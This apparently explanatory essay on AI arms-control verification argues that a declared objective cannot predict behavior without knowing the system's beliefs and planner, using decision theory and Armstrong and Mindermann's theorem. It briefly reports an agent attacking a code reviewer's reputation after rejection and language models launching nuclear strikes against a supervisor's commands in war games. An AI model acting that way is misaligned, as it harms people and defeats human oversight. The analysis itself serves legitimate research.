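# Why a declared AI objective underdetermines behavior when beliefs and planner are unverified

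## Objective, beliefs and planner: the three parts behind an AI system's choice

In artificial intelligence, an objective is whatever ranks outcomes as better or worse for a system that must choose between actions. It may be a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, or a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome. It may also be a written statement of goals, like the specifications that companies publish for their language models. A *declared objective* is the objective that a party tells others its AI system pursues. Two states or companies that distrust each other might start by asking about objectives, because each wants to know what the other's system would do in a dispute.

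An objective does not produce action on its own. The system also needs beliefs about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, and a planner that uses the objective and beliefs to choose an action. Two systems with the same objective can therefore act in opposite ways if their beliefs or planners differ. An inspector who has seen only the objective cannot tell which of the two systems the other side has built.

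### What current proposals would check

In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Such a promise is more useful if each side can verify that the other keeps it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes the prover (the inspected party), who tries to show credibly that it complies, from the verifier (the inspector), who draws what inferences it can from the available information. Under many agreements each state would be both at once. The verifier has to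 expect serious opposition, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states may spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

Most proposals focus on hardware and what runs on it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for continuous on-site checks of total chip use at declared sites, and for rerunning declared workloads to check the declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks, which are to confirm that declared uses of large-scale computing power comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared ones. It describes six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that record things such as power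 use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Much of the technology does not exist yet, or nobody has seriously tried to break it.

Chips suit this sort of inspection because they are physical objects, and a big training run needs thousands of them, along with a lot of power and cooling. Harack and his co-authors think that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-center computation verifiable. But they expect verification of detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of such effort.

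An AI system's goals are harder to verify than its chips. Baker's team would let an inspector run agreed tests on a declared model, but they treat it as a separate question whether passing those tests, or staying under a limit on training computation, meets the concern that led to the rule. Daley (2026) makes a similar point in *Proving the Negative*, using a US-China deal on declared training runs as a reference case. He treats the amount of computation as a warning indicator, distinct from the capability that worries people. No instrument can measure an AI system's goals directly. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recall that inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty measured neutrons to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. They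 argue that AI offers no comparable measurement, and that interpretability research, which tries to explain the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can understand, does not yet give evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

Intelligence analysts have a related difficulty because they are used to adversaries whose goals they can reconstruct from ideology, money or past operations. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) warns that this habit works badly with AI agents. In one case it describes, an agent instructed to get its code accepted tried to damage a reviewer's reputation after the reviewer rejected the code. The instruction would have looked harmless to anyone who read it beforehand.

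Suppose the inspected party discloses its system's objective and the inspector can confirm that it is genuine. Present methods cannot confirm this, but a wary state might agree to the disclosure. Daley stresses that each additional measure of assurance can expose strategically valuable information, and a short statement of the objective probably exposes less than most measures.

### The terms

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) supplies most of the vocabulary. The paper is about how a machine might work out what a human wants, but its definitions fit any agent. A *policy*, written π, is the full rule for what the agent does in every situation. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number to every pair of situation and action. A *planner* takes a reward function as input and outputs a policy. In the paper, the planner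 includes all of the agent's rationality and biases, so it must also include any mistaken beliefs.

For two rivals, it helps to consider beliefs separately from the planner. *Planner* then has a narrower sense, the procedure for searching and choosing once the beliefs are fixed. A *belief* is a probability that the system assigns, or acts as if it assigns, to some state of affairs, such as a neighbor attacking this week. A *prior* is the set of probabilities the system starts with before it learns from observation. Its belief when it chooses depends on both the prior and what it has observed since.

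The *world model* is the system's beliefs about what each action would lead to. Armstrong and Mindermann write it as a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and a function T that gives, for any state s and action a, the probability of arriving in each possible next state s′. A reward function can leave T completely unspecified. For example, someone can want as few deaths as possible and still be badly wrong about which actions kill people.

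### The expected-utility rule

Decision theory has a standard way of putting the parts together. Write p(s) for the probability of state s, and u(s,a) for the utility of what results when the agent takes action a in that state. The rule is to choose the action a that maximizes

Σₛ p(s) u(s,a),

that is, the average of the utilities, with each one weighted by the probability of its state. The entry on rivals to this theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides it into three components: a utility function, a probability function, and an "aggregation norm" under which an act is worth its expected utility. The first corresponds to the objective and the second to the beliefs. The third belongs to the planner, though it is only part of what a planner does. A textbook problem lists the available acts in advance, whereas a real system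 usually has to search for them.

The umbrella example from the entry on expected utility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows how the pieces interact. A walker with an umbrella stays dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 in any weather. Without it the walker gets 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. If the chance of rain is 60%, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4, so the walker should take it. The entry then changes the utilities to 4, 2 and 8. The order of preference is the same as before, but now leaving the umbrella wins, by 4.4 to 4. The sizes of the utilities matter, and a declaration that gave only a ranking of outcomes would leave out something that affects the choice. (What does not matter is the scale. Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes the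 advice.)

Changing the chance of rain in the same table can also change the advice. With the original utilities and a 40% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 6 and taking it is worth 5, so the advice switches to leaving it. Declaring the full utility function prevents changes to the walker's choice through the utilities, but not through the chance of rain.

### What a declaration is for

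An inspector who knew an AI system's whole policy could look up what the system does in any situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume their observer has this knowledge, and they remark that it has nothing left to learn by watching, since it can already predict every action. A declared objective would not improve those predictions, so it may seem odd for an inspector worried about conduct to ask for one.

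Nobody is in that position with a complex system. If thirty yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are more than a billion possible situations, and a crisis involves far more than thirty facts. Tests cover a tiny share of these situations, and nobody has seen the cases that matter most to a rival, such as the opening hours of a war. An objective is short by comparison and applies to new cases as well as old ones. In 2000, Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

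Their remark applies more to an engineer than to an inspector. An engineer who takes over a reward function puts it into a new system, chooses the world model and planner, and searches for a good policy. An inspector wants to know what the other side's system will do with the beliefs and planner it already has. If the inspector fills those gaps with its own view of the world, it forecasts how the system would act if it shared the inspector's beliefs. That forecast may be right, but the objective doesn't guarantee it.

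### A crisis adviser

Armed forces already plan to use AI for advice in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz describe the US strategy for joint command and control, whose three pillars are "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is central to the second, where it analyzes incoming information to speed up a commander's decisions. They also review experiments in which language models played national decision-makers. All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested in 2024 escalated to a statistically significant degree. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models and again found catastrophic behavior, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's commands. Those models are old now, but the problem of diagnosis remains. An observer who sees a model escalate does not yet know whether the cause was its objective, its expectations of the other side, or the way it reasoned from one to the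 other.

We can state the problem exactly using a much simpler adviser. Its objective is to minimize expected deaths, counting every death equally. It must recommend one of two actions, and the rival either attacks or does not.

| Deaths | Rival attacks | Rival does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10,000 | 0 |
| Strike first | 500 | 500 |

Let q be the probability that the rival attacks. Holding back leads to 10,000 × q expected deaths, while striking first leads to 500 whatever q is. The two are equal when q = 500/10,000, or 5%, so the adviser recommends a strike when q is above 5% and holding back when it is below.

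With q at 2%, holding back leads to 200 expected deaths and a strike leads to 500, so the adviser recommends holding back. With q at 8%, holding back leads to 800 expected deaths and a strike still leads to 500, so the adviser recommends striking first. The objective is the same in both cases. An inspector who examined it would find a genuine and humane instruction, but could not tell from it which recommendation the adviser would make.

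The declaration still has some value. An inspector who also knew the table could conclude that this adviser will not recommend a strike when it puts the chance of attack at 2%, which no one could conclude about a system with unknown aims. But that forecast is conditional on a number inside the other side's system. The inspector in this example is the rival and may know that it plans no attack, but this knowledge doesn't help, because the recommendation depends on the adviser's estimate of the rival's intentions. The actual intentions matter only so far as they affect that estimate, and honest analysts could easily put the chance of attack above or below 5%.

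The objective, "minimize expected deaths", does not include the figures in the table either. The 10,000 and 500 are the world model's forecasts of what each action would lead to. The notation u(s,a) tends to hide this because it combines predicting what happens if the agent does a in state s with scoring the result. Only the scoring belongs to the objective. The 5% threshold is a ratio of two such forecasts, so an inspector who knows only the objective does not know the point at which the adviser's recommendation would change.

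Under the rule as written, the probability of each state is the same whatever the agent does, but in a real crisis, preparing for a strike might well provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. This simplification does not affect the arithmetic here, because a first strike results in 500 deaths in either column. The only probability that matters is that of an attack if the adviser's side does not strike first.

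An adviser of this kind would also be compatible with the promise that Trump and Xi made, because a human would still make the decision. But the human would make it on advice that had changed from "hold" to "strike" because one estimate moved by six percentage points.

### Three parts, or one network

Some programs keep their scoring function, forecasting module and search routine in separate files, so the owner could disclose the first and withhold the other two. A neural network need not be divided this way. Training adjusts its many weights together, and there may be no place among them that holds the objective and no single number that represents the chance of attack. A network might recommend a strike in exactly the situations where an expected-death minimizer with q above 5% would, without ever calculating an expectation.

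Philosophers have long had the same dispute about people. On one view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories calls psychological realism, a utility function corresponds to something real, such as the strength of a desire. On the other, it is only a convenient way to represent preferences. Similar questions arise about probabilities. The encyclopedia's entry on expected utility adds that a theory may predict choices correctly without accurately modeling the mechanism behind them. Splitting a system into objective, beliefs and planner is therefore primarily a way of describing it, and can be very useful even if nothing inside the machine matches the three parts one for one. Behavior alone does not determine where one part ends and the next begins, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved for planners and rewards. This is a practical difficulty for an inspector, because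 the "objective" of a trained network may be a description that its owner picked from several that fit.

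## Why behavior has no unique split into reward and planner

The owner of a trained network can describe it with many different "objectives". Armstrong and Mindermann (NeurIPS 2018) proved that even complete knowledge of a person's behavior rules out no goal unless the observer assumes something about how the person plans. The result also applies in reverse, so an inspector who knows only the goal cannot work out the behavior without a similar assumption.

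### The theorem

A planner p turns a reward function R into a policy, written p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann call the pair (p, R) a *decomposition* of a policy π if p(R) = π. Their observer already knows both π and the environment, and only has to find the right pair.

Their Theorem 1 shows that the policy π alone is not enough to identify the split into reward and planner. For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem also shows that for every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, some reward function R gives p(R) = π. This is true almost by definition, because a planner produces a policy only from a reward function.

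A simplified version of the crisis adviser might face only two situations, an alarm and no alarm. It recommends a strike after an alarm and holding back otherwise. These recommendations could come from an adviser that aims to save lives and trusts its alarms. They could also come from one that aims to cause as many deaths as possible but is always wrong about which action would do so, or from one that has no aim and follows a fixed list of responses.

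The same point has a form in probabilities. The chance of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

and nobody can compute it without P(p), a probability for each possible planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see here an instance of Hume's principle that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

Ignorance of the reward function would matter less if a cautious machine could find a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Define the *regret* of a policy as the gap between the best expected total reward and the total that the policy earns. In 2017 Everitt and co-authors studied agents whose reward signal may be corrupt, and proved that for any policy π

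max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to their own problem. Whatever the machine does, some reward function gives it at least half the maximum possible regret.

The bound is easy to derive here because the negative of every allowed reward function is also allowed. Under the reward function with the widest gap, D, between its best and worst policies, the machine's policy falls short of the best by some amount x and beats the worst by D − x. If the sign of every reward is reversed, the worst policy becomes the best, and the machine's policy falls short of it by D − x. These two shortfalls add up to D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more. For example, if one of two buttons earns a point and the other loses a point, and the machine does not know which is which, it can limit its expected regret to 1 out of a possible 2 by tossing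 a coin, and no other method guarantees less.

### Ambiguity when the planner is known

Researchers knew long before 2018 that behavior does not determine a reward function. Ng and Russell discussed the problem in 2000, when they introduced *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. Work in this field normally assumes that the demonstrator plans optimally, or nearly so, but many reward functions still fit the demonstrations. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that one of them is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

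Amin and Singh divided the ambiguity into two kinds in 2016. *Representational* ambiguity covers only harmless changes of scale, like those in the umbrella example. *Experimental* ambiguity comes from watching the agent in too few environments, and an observer can remove it by watching optimal behavior in a class of environments that includes all possible transition probabilities.

The experimental kind includes a family of changes known as reward shaping, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe in their survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r(s,a) with

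r(s,a) + β Σₛ′ T(s′ | s,a) h(s′) − h(s).

Here T is the transition function from the world model, and β is the discount factor, which makes a reward one step later count for slightly less. The agent now gets extra reward for heading toward a state with high h and loses it on leaving that state. Over a long run these gains and losses cancel, except for the h of the starting state, which no action can change. Every policy's total reward therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

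Collecting more data from the same environment does not remove this ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable under several kinds of evidence, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action. They found that several reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data. For an agent that chooses noisily but in a known way, with known T and β, the reward functions that fit are exactly those that differ from one another by shaping, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026).

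Shaping can alter behavior when the world changes, because the bonuses cancel only if the T in the formula is the T that the agent faces. Rawat and Rust note that two reward functions that produce identical behavior under the old transition probabilities can produce different behavior under new ones. Suppose a state estimates its system's reward function from years of peacetime conduct and declares the result in good faith. The declared function could reproduce all of that conduct and still give wrong forecasts for a war, where the same actions have different effects.

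This ambiguity can be resolved, at least in principle. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and co-authors that observing the agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the reward function up to a constant. The proof requires a known planner, as does Amin and Singh's remedy. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind of ambiguity, which arises when the agent may be irrational in unknown ways, and show that observing it in more environments need not remove this ambiguity. Even after observing the agent in every environment, an observer may still be unable to tell whether it was pursuing one goal well or another one badly.

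### Three degenerate pairs

The planner in the proof ignores its reward function, so it seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an observer cannot rule out such pairs by choosing the simplest pair that fits the behavior, although scientists rely on this rule, Occam's razor, when many theories fit the same data. They begin with three pairs that anyone can build from a policy π, which they call degenerate.

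| Pair | Planner | Reward function | Shortfall of π by that reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | None |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π prescribes, 0 for any other | None |
| Negated greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π prescribes, 0 for any other | One point at every step |

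For the two-situation adviser, the indifferent pair is a fixed list of recommendations with no goal. The greedy pair describes an adviser whose goal is to recommend a strike after an alarm and hold back otherwise, and who pursues that goal perfectly. The negated greedy pair describes an adviser with the opposite goal who always chooses the worst action for achieving it. All three pairs predict the adviser's behavior without error, but none contains anything a person would recognize as the adviser's purpose.

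### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann compare pairs by their *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Their argument starts from the simplest pair that fits the policy π. One short instruction applies that pair's planner to its reward function to produce π, and only a few more turn π into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, these define a reward function that checks whether an action is the one π would take, and a planner that picks the action with the largest reward.

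The shortest program for a degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest program for any fitting pair, where c is the length of those extra instructions. This constant does not grow with the complexity of the behavior. If a human policy needed a program of a billion bits and the extra instructions needed a thousand, the programs for the degenerate pairs would be within one part in a million of the minimum length.

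A similar argument covers the reverse of any goal. Define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

If a planner p and a reward R fit the behavior, then −p and −R fit it too, and the second description needs only two more minus signs. For example, "minimizes deaths, and plans well" describes the same behavior as "maximizes deaths, and always picks the worst plan for doing so," and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

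Both results depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the pair that people consider right has the code "0" and every other pair has a very long code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, like flipping a sign or finding a maximum, have short code. This seems fair, since a language designed to favor one pair would have the answer built in.

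A natural repair is to penalize running time as well as length. This seems to count against the greedy pair, whose planner has to run π once for every available action. But it doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as π, or the other two pairs if the planner may read the reward function's source code. Another suggestion was to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow hybrids that use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others.

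### The disputed step

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but cannot prove, that the "reasonable" reward-planner pair, the one people would endorse, is more complex than the degenerate pairs. A proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", which nobody has, and a good definition would come close to solving the whole problem.

Part of their case is that human biases are very detailed. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable decomposition has to specify the size of every such effect for every person. Another part of their case is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Psychologists found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and that some subjects changed their minds about which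 answer to a choice problem was rational after hearing an argument for the other one. If judgments of rationality depend on culture and on the arguments people have heard, a decomposition contains information about whoever made it as well as about the behavior. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behavior without finding one.

A defender of Occam's razor can accept all this and still resist the conclusion. Every degenerate pair contains π, so its program must generate π. Suppose the shortest way to do that is to apply the reasonable planner to the reasonable reward function. The program for each degenerate pair would then contain the reasonable pair plus a little extra code, and a search that tried programs in order of length would reach the reasonable pair first. Ruling this out requires showing that the reasonable pair is more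 complicated than the simplest program that produces the same behavior, not just that it is complicated.

The defender can add that the argument seems to prove too much. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, which also allows degenerate splits, such as empty initial conditions with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

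The answer to this second point is that the two problems differ. A physicist who only wants to predict events can use any split that generates them, just as someone who only wants to predict a person's behavior can use a degenerate pair of reward and planner. The choice of split matters for other questions, such as what the person would want if they made fewer mistakes. The defender replies that physicists also ask questions that depend on the split when they ask what would have happened under other initial conditions.

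The reply to the first point is that a reasonable pair also determines the agent's bias function, which is how far its behavior in each situation falls short of the best behavior under its reward function. For a human, this function varies with the situation in complex ways, while for the degenerate pairs it is trivial, as the last column of the table shows. A program for the reasonable pair must therefore contain enough information to produce both the policy and the bias function. It must be longer than a program for the policy alone, unless a short calculation can derive the bias function from the policy.

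The defender objects that this assumes what it is meant to prove. If the shortest program for the policy already computes the reasonable planner and reward function, the bias function adds almost nothing to its length. The other side grants that this is possible, but treats the lack of any known short calculation as evidence against it. Neither side has a proof. The defender has found a real gap in the argument, though the failure to find such a calculation is still some evidence against the defender's view.

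Even if the reasonable pair of reward and planner is simpler than the reversed one, the reversed goal remains possible. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program length, so a reversed pair that is three bits longer is still one-eighth as likely as the reasonable one. That gives little assurance when the question is whether an objective favors fewer deaths or more.

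### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*. For example, people might assume that others seldom want to be hurt, or that paying more because of a random number is an error, while paying more for better chocolate is a preference.

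Two rival states cannot assume such agreement. Suppose the full crisis adviser recommends a strike when most analysts would put the chance of attack at 3%, below the 5% threshold. Its owner may blame a mistake, saying that the system overestimates threats, while the inspector may blame the system's goal, saying that it gives too little weight to the inspector's own citizens. A record of the adviser's recommendations may not settle the disagreement, however long it is.

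Recent research still needs assumptions of this kind, though some of it makes weaker ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. The paper first assumes only that the learner's average regret per step shrinks toward zero. In the simplest setting, where the learner faces the same choice repeatedly, the observer can do well at identifying the best action by guessing the learner's most recent one. But the observer cannot recover the rest of the reward function. For any method the observer uses, some learner that meets this assumption makes the observer's total error grow in proportion to time.

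An observer can learn more about the reward function by making a stronger assumption about the planner, namely that the learner settles into choosing each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward times a known constant. The ratio between how often the learner takes two actions then depends on the difference between their rewards, so the frequencies show how far apart the rewards are as well as how they rank. For this learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that estimates based on frequencies approach the true rewards, provided that the observer knows the sum of the rewards.

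Work on several interacting agents has the same limitation. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) assumes that some players are at least approximately optimal. It aims to recover a reward function that approximately preserves the players' strategic behavior, rather than the exact one.

Rawat and Rust explain that, without restrictions, an agent's behavior cannot reveal its reward function, its beliefs about the effects of its actions and its discount factor all together. By their count, a problem with ten states and three actions has more than 300 of these unknowns, while the complete policy supplies only 20 numbers. Economists usually add an assumption about beliefs. A common one is *rational expectations*, the assumption that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. This may be reasonable for car buyers, but someone inspecting a rival's AI system cannot start from it, because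 they are partly trying to find out whether the system's beliefs are accurate.

### The inspector's side

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the policy π and tries to infer the reward function R. An inspector who has verified a declared objective has the reverse problem of inferring π from R. The first half of Theorem 1 also covers this case, because it holds for every combination of a policy and a reward function. If R is "minimize expected deaths," then for any policy, including the most aggressive one, some planner turns R into that policy, so verifying R alone rules out no policy.

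The two-situation adviser has four possible policies: always recommend a strike, never recommend one, recommend one only after an alarm, or recommend one only when there is no alarm. An inspector who learns for certain that the adviser's objective is to minimize deaths still cannot rule out any of them.

The same point follows from the earlier probability formula. The inspector wants P(π | R), a forecast of behavior given the objective, and this depends on P(p), the probability the inspector assigns to each planner. A humane objective is reassuring only to someone who already expects a competent planner with roughly accurate beliefs. Occam's razor is a weak basis for that expectation when a rival built the system or chose which description of it to disclose. It may be a fair guide to what nature produces, but a rival with something to hide has no reason to prefer the simplest planner.

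If the inspector also knew the planner, defined broadly to include beliefs, they could calculate the policy p(R). In practice, an inspector might narrow the planner down to a set of candidates. The policy could then be any that those candidates produce from R, and how useful the declaration is depends on how much those policies differ.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines a case that is fairly favorable to the observer. The observer sees the utility the system receives, and assumes that the system maximizes expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it was observed. The only unknown is the system's model of the underlying causes. The paper finds that the observer can sometimes rule out certain decisions in a new environment, but in other cases can't rule out any.

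A known reward function helps someone who can also watch the system act. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis servers, who almost certainly want to win the game. The researchers assumed this objective and placed some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs. They could then infer from the direction of the serves how the players thought each choice affected their chances. A declared objective might similarly help an inspector infer an AI system's beliefs, if the declaration is true and the inspector sees enough of the system's behavior.

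The planner in the theorem's proof is a fixed list of actions that ignores the reward function, so one could object that the theorem is too trivial to worry anyone. An inspector who could run this planner would supply a different reward function, see that the output had not changed, and conclude that the declared objective had no effect. But this test requires access to the planner, which an owner who discloses only the objective does not give. A more serious problem with the objection is that the theorem does not depend on planners being strange, and policies can also diverge when every part of the system looks normal.

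Armstrong and Mindermann describe such a case in an appendix. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Only the two remaining tens can beat her, and Bob is unlikely to hold them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and judge Bob's cards by the odds, which favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and judge his cards by his manner, which suggests that he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. Alice plans sensibly under both explanations, and real players judge cards in both ways. An observer might learn which explanation is true from her other hands, or from the procedure in her head if the observer could tell what its parts stood for.

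Suppose an inspector starts with Alice's objective and is certain that she wants money. She calls if she judges Bob's hand by the odds and folds if she judges it by his confidence. In both cases she is trying to win as much as she can, and only the probability she assigns to two cards she cannot see is different.

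## Prior probabilities: how they can do the work of a changed objective

Alice's play changed with the probability she gave to two hidden cards, just as it would have changed if she had wanted something else. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, this exchange between beliefs and goals is exact. Let p and q be two probability functions over the same states, with p(s) above zero wherever q(s) is. Then for every action a

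Σₛ q(s) u(s,a) = Σₛ p(s) [q(s)/p(s)] u(s,a).

The two sides are equal because p(s) cancels on the right, but they describe different agents. The left side is the expected utility of a for an agent with beliefs q and utility function u. The right side is the expected utility of a for an agent with beliefs p whose utility function is u multiplied by q(s)/p(s) in each state s. Both agents give every action the same score, so they make the same choices.

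### Two advisers, one recommendation

Suppose the crisis adviser puts the chance of attack at 8%, while a calmer one would put it at 2%. The ratio q(s)/p(s) is 0.08/0.02, or 4, if the rival attacks, and 0.92/0.98, or about 0.94, if it does not. An adviser that put the chance at 2% but multiplied deaths by these weights would reach the same totals.

| Adviser | Chance of attack | Weight on deaths if the rival attacks | Weight on deaths otherwise | Total for holding back | Total for striking first |
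|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 8% | 1 | 1 | 800 | 500 |
| Weighted | 2% | 4 | 0.94 | 800 | 500 |

Both advisers recommend a strike. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the choice, so the weighted adviser in effect counts one death during an attack as 4.26 deaths at any other time. An inspector would see this unequal weighting at once in a declared objective, but the pessimistic adviser gives the same advice with an objective that counts every death equally.

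New evidence doesn't help tell the two advisers apart either. If a report is twice as likely to arrive when an attack is coming, Bayes' rule for updating probabilities doubles both advisers' odds of attack. The pessimistic adviser goes from odds of 8 to 92 to odds of 16 to 92, a probability of 14.8%. The weighted adviser goes from 2 to 98 to 4 to 98, or 3.9%, but it multiplies the 4 by 4.26 and so again acts as though the probability were 14.8%. As long as both interpret reports the same way, every recommendation in their logs will match.

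No prior over the two states can make the adviser prefer more deaths to fewer within a state, because the weights are ratios of probabilities and so are never negative. If the table had a third action that led to 700 deaths whether or not the rival attacked, no belief about the attack would lead the adviser to recommend it, because striking first leads to 500 in both cases. An inspector who had verified both the objective and the whole table could rule that action out.

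### Betting on a wife's survival

Economists and philosophers encountered this identity while trying to measure beliefs. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proposed inferring a person's probability for an event from the bets they will accept on it, and in 1954 Leonard Savage developed the idea into a theory. If someone is offered the same prize on either of two events, the event they choose to bet on is the one they think more likely. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms acts as if they maximized expected utility, with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is the same in every state.

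*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987) raises a difficulty for Savage's method of inferring beliefs from choices between bets. As Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci retell the case in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory* (2022), a man's wife must undergo a dangerous operation, and he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He can choose to receive $100 if she survives or $100 if a coin lands heads. He may well bet on her survival, because $100 would be almost worthless to him without her. An observer who used Savage's method would conclude that he thinks she will probably live.

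In reply, Savage redescribed the consequences as outcomes like "$100 and she is dead" and "$100 and she is alive", each of which can keep a fixed value. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, objects that Savage's theory then needs the man to have preferences about impossible options, such as one that pays "$50 and she is alive" even if she dies.

Two of Baccelli's versions of the husband show when an observer could notice the problem. In both, the husband believes his wife has a one-half chance of surviving, and he values money in proportion to its amount if she lives. The cautious husband would value money by its square root if she died. For a $100 prize, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives than bet on her death. For a $9 prize, he would rather bet on her death. Reversals like this violate Savage's axioms, so the observer learns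 that the bets are a poor guide to his beliefs.

The downhearted husband would get half as much from every dollar if his wife died. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and he bets exactly like a man who thinks she has a two-thirds chance of living. Watching more bets of this kind would not correct an observer who took that to be his belief. The case of the weighted adviser has the same structure, with a larger ratio between the weights.

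The axioms therefore do not fix the probabilities. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) shows that any probability function that gives every state a positive chance can represent the same choices, if the utilities change to compensate. He gives an example, in the style of a 1990 paper by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, where the inferred probability depends on the currency. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if some event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount, and is indifferent between winning $10 if the event happens and $10 if it doesn't, seems to give the event a probability of one half. But the same person would need a prize of €20 if the event happens to match €10 if it doesn't, so an observer who assumed a euro was equally valuable in both cases would infer a probability of one third.

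Economists disagree about what follows from this. Edi Karni calls the assumption that utility does not vary with the state a convention, since no choice could confirm it. Robert Nau concluded that "true probability" makes sense only as a primitive notion that people report in words. Jacques Drèze looked for a solution in cases where people can influence the event, as an archer can influence whether an arrow hits the target. Drèze and Rustichini hold that observable choices do not identify the probabilities of events that nobody can influence, and they suggest asking people about hypothetical choices instead.

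### What knowing the utilities adds

The observers in these papers see choices but not utilities, whereas an inspector who has verified a declared objective knows the utilities. If u is known, including how it varies with the state, the identity implies that only one probability function can fit all the choices. Baccelli makes this point about the husband, saying that an observer who knows his utilities can infer the probability from his bets.

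In the crisis example, the inspector could ask the adviser about first strikes that would kill different numbers of people. If it recommends striking whenever the number is below 800 and holding back when it is above, then 10,000 × q must equal 800, so q is 8%. If the system's objective is unverified, the same answers might come from the weighted adviser, whose estimate of q is 2%.

To infer q, the inspector has to know the system's true objective and how many deaths it expects if it holds back and the rival attacks. The switch at 800 depends only on the product of q and that number, so a system that expected 20,000 deaths and put the chance of attack at 4% would switch at the same point. The inference also fails for states in which nothing the agent does affects its utility. If the husband were so devastated by his wife's death that no sum of money mattered to him, he would never bet on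 it, however likely he thought it was.

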